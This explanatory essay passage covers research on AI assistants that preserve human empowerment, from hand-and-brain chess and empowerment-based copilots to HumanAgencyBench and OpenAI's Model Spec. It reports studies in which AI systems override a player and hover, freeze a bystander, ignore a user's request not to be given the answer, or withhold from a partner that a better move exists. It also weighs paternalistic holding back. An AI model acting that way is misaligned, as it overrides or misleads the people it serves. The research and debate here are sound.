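In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, twenty-one members of a chess club played hand-and-brain chess with an AI. Before every move, they could choose to be the hand or the brain. The AI, a version of Maia, played like an intermediate club player, so it was stronger than some of them and weaker than others. They did not know its strength.

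The players changed roles on 405 of their 1,167 moves, and chose each role about half the time. In interviews, some said they became the hand when they had too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. Others became the brain to stop the AI from losing a valuable piece. Some chose a role on an obvious move to test whether the AI would find it.

After players changed roles, their moves lost the team the equivalent of 0.79 pawns on average, compared with 0.60 when they kept the same role. Switching may not have caused the mistakes, since people may switch when they don't know what to do. But the result suggests that having control over one's role doesn't guarantee better decisions.

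### Measuring how much a person can change

An AI can sometimes help without knowing what a person wants, by making sure that the person's actions make a difference. Empowerment measures this as the most information that someone's actions can carry about the state they end up in. If A stands for the person's actions, S for the later state and s for the present one, the formula is:

empowerment(s) = max [H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)]

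H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about what will happen when the person's action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different rooms, and D leads to the same room as C. Suppose the person can try any door, and stays put if they can't get through.

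| Open doors | Possible outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay | 0 bits |
| C | Stay, room C | 1 bit |
| B and C | Stay, room B, room C | 1.58 bits |
| All four | Stay, room B, room C | 1.58 bits |

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes, so opening A and D does not increase empowerment.

Empowerment falls when an AI interferes. Suppose a person steers a vehicle left or right, and the AI obeys half the time and otherwise picks a direction at random. The vehicle then goes the way the person wanted 75% of the time, and empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.19. If the AI produces the same result whatever the person does, empowerment is zero, even if the result is excellent. Brian is in this position if Dana can adjust her own turn to reach the same cure whatever he does.

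Du and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person trapped by four heavy blocks in the centre of a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. One version guessed the goal from the person's movements. When one of the two goals it considered was right, the person always arrived, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither was right, the person arrived only 55% of the time. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving no further clue. A version that maximised empowerment always got the person to the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average.

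The researchers also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for keeping a rough estimate of the player's empowerment high. Players said the second copilot kept the craft steadier but gave them less sideways control. Although they had less influence over individual movements, they were better able to land where they wanted.

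When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering spacecraft can still go almost anywhere, but the player can't win by hovering.

### An assistant that writes only the obvious part

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) used a variant called effective empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves and favours the states that person wants to reach. The researchers tested it in Overcooked and a gridworld. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) then applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These models often write a long block that rests on one wrong assumption, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair.

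The researchers took existing programs, cut each one at a random point and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to fill in what almost anyone would write next and to stop where the program could go in several directions. The method needs no ratings from users.

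Another language model first played the programmer on 554 competition problems. One assistant trained for empowerment had more than twice the success rate of the best alternative. Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, and 14 of them preferred the one trained for empowerment. It made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's.

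The other assistant was an untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions, so people may simply have liked shorter suggestions and fewer interruptions. They also tested a less restrained assistant than the one in the simulation. The probability threshold for the whole continuation was about 80% in the simulation but about 6% in the human study, a setting that people in a pilot study had tended to prefer. None of these results establishes that people wrote better programs or learned more.

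Predictable code can also contain an important decision. When the shop owner's agent stores customers' passwords, the usual method may be predictable but unsafe. Beginners also need practice with the routine code that experts are glad to skip.

### Whose options, and how many

An AI that gives one person more options can take options away from someone else. For example, an assistant might keep a manager's calendar flexible by reserving all the best meeting rooms. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

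| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm from letting the assistant freeze the bystander depended on the assistant's objective, and was greatest when the assistant pursued the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant using the empowerment calculation had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

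An assistant can instead maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight, and note there is no correct answer about whom to favour. An AI on Brian's team would face the same choice if the only way to give him more options was to use up Jane's cards.

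More options may not help even the person who gets them. A patient who can choose among twelve treatments has more empowerment than one who can choose between two, even if ten of the twelve are useless. Some of the chess players took the role of the hand because they wanted fewer choices. Effective empowerment avoids part of this problem, but someone who always makes the same choice scores zero on it, even if they could choose differently and are getting exactly what they want.

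An option is also of little use to a person who doesn't know about it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure that can account for what people know about the AI's actions and how they expect others to behave. The work is theoretical and assumes the AI has a model of how people behave when pursuing different goals. Empowerment was attractive partly because an AI could help without knowing much about a person, and each refinement like this gives up some of that advantage.

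### What chatbots do when a decision belongs to the user

Most chatbots have no built-in measure of empowerment, but researchers can test whether the chatbots' answers leave people room to decide. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. One language model wrote the requests and another scored the answers. In the fourth behaviour's name, "defer" means leaving a decision to the person.

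| Behaviour | The simulated user | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long passage | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
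| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the AI | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall and did best at leaving important decisions to the user, with 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they did worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1%. This may be because a model inclined to push back will do well when it should decline a request and badly when it should accept a strange preference. xAI's models had the reverse pattern, doing worst on the two behaviours that most require resisting the user and well on the other four.

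Newer models did better on some measures but not on others. Four of the latest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10%. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are better evidence that such behaviour can change quickly than of how current chatbots behave.

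People disagree about which answers support agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, their agreement with one another was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI judge's agreement with their average rating was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. Each test is a single message from an imaginary user, so it can't show whether a real person ends up with more influence.

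The learning tests are the hardest to dispute because the user explicitly asks not to be told the answer. Models typically gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer anyway, which served neither the user's wishes nor their independence.

### What OpenAI's policy promises

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". The document aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it makes as many rules as possible into defaults that users can override.

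OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, adds that models should help people "make their own best decisions". They should not steer users towards an agenda, but should give critical feedback where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites human autonomy as a reason for having models follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity as their own goal.

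Autonomy here mostly means that people get the help they ask for. *HumanAgencyBench* instead rewards a model for declining to make a life decision, even when the user begs it to. OpenAI's models averaged 26.1% on those tests, with scores ranging from 2.1% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 48.8% for o3. These low scores don't prove that the models broke the policy, because a model is following instructions when it makes a decision that the user asked it to make.

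The learning tests are a fairer check on the policy, because giving away the answer goes against the request. GPT-5 scored highest among OpenAI's models, at 42.9%. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 policy that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. The benchmark tested older models, so it cannot show whether the update changed how models behave.

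### What holding back costs

An AI that leaves room for a person may do the task less well. In the coin-flip chess games, the expector engine lost 0.21 percentage points more than Leela on each of its own moves, while its weak partner lost 0.84 fewer on each of theirs. At those rates, the team gains only if the partner makes more than a fifth of the moves. That threshold is rough, because the researchers designed the engine for games in which either partner was equally likely to move, and some of its gains came from tricking opponents. Outside chess too, choosing a worse plan because a person could continue it makes sense only if that person might take over.

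Holding back can also be paternalistic. Someone who has compared two job offers for weeks may want a straight recommendation, and an AI that replies with questions puts its own view of what is good for them ahead of their request. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer a low-scoring assistant. An experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and still want an immediate answer rather than a clarifying question.

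An AI that holds back may also be less than candid. When a chess engine passes over its best move to suit a partner, the partner isn't told. If an AI suggested a simpler treatment because a doctor could manage it more easily alone, the doctor would need to know that a better one existed. The AI could be honest by describing both treatments and explaining the difference, but the doctor might then choose the better one and be unable to carry on if the AI failed.

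A more respectful approach is to ask people which skills they want to keep. A programmer might want to stay good at finding errors but not care about writing installation scripts. The AI could then write the scripts in full but only give hints about errors, with fewer hints as the programmer improved. Someone who solves puzzles for the challenge could ask for no help at all. The AI would help less only where the person had chosen that, so the reduced help would be neither paternalistic nor hidden.

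People's wishes also change, so asking once at the start is not enough. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people do with each other. A programmer who asked for hints on Monday may want the answer on Friday, with a deadline an hour away. The AI should probably give it, but if every day has a deadline, the programmer will lose the skill anyway. When it checks in, the AI could at least tell the programmer how often this has happened and let them decide whether to change the arrangement.

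People may also choose badly because they can't predict which skills they will need. The programmer who gave up installation scripts may need them in the next job. And the person who chooses doesn't always bear the consequences. A surgeon might be content to lose a skill that a patient will need when the AI is unavailable, so a hospital has good reason to require surgeons to keep some skills even if they would rather not.
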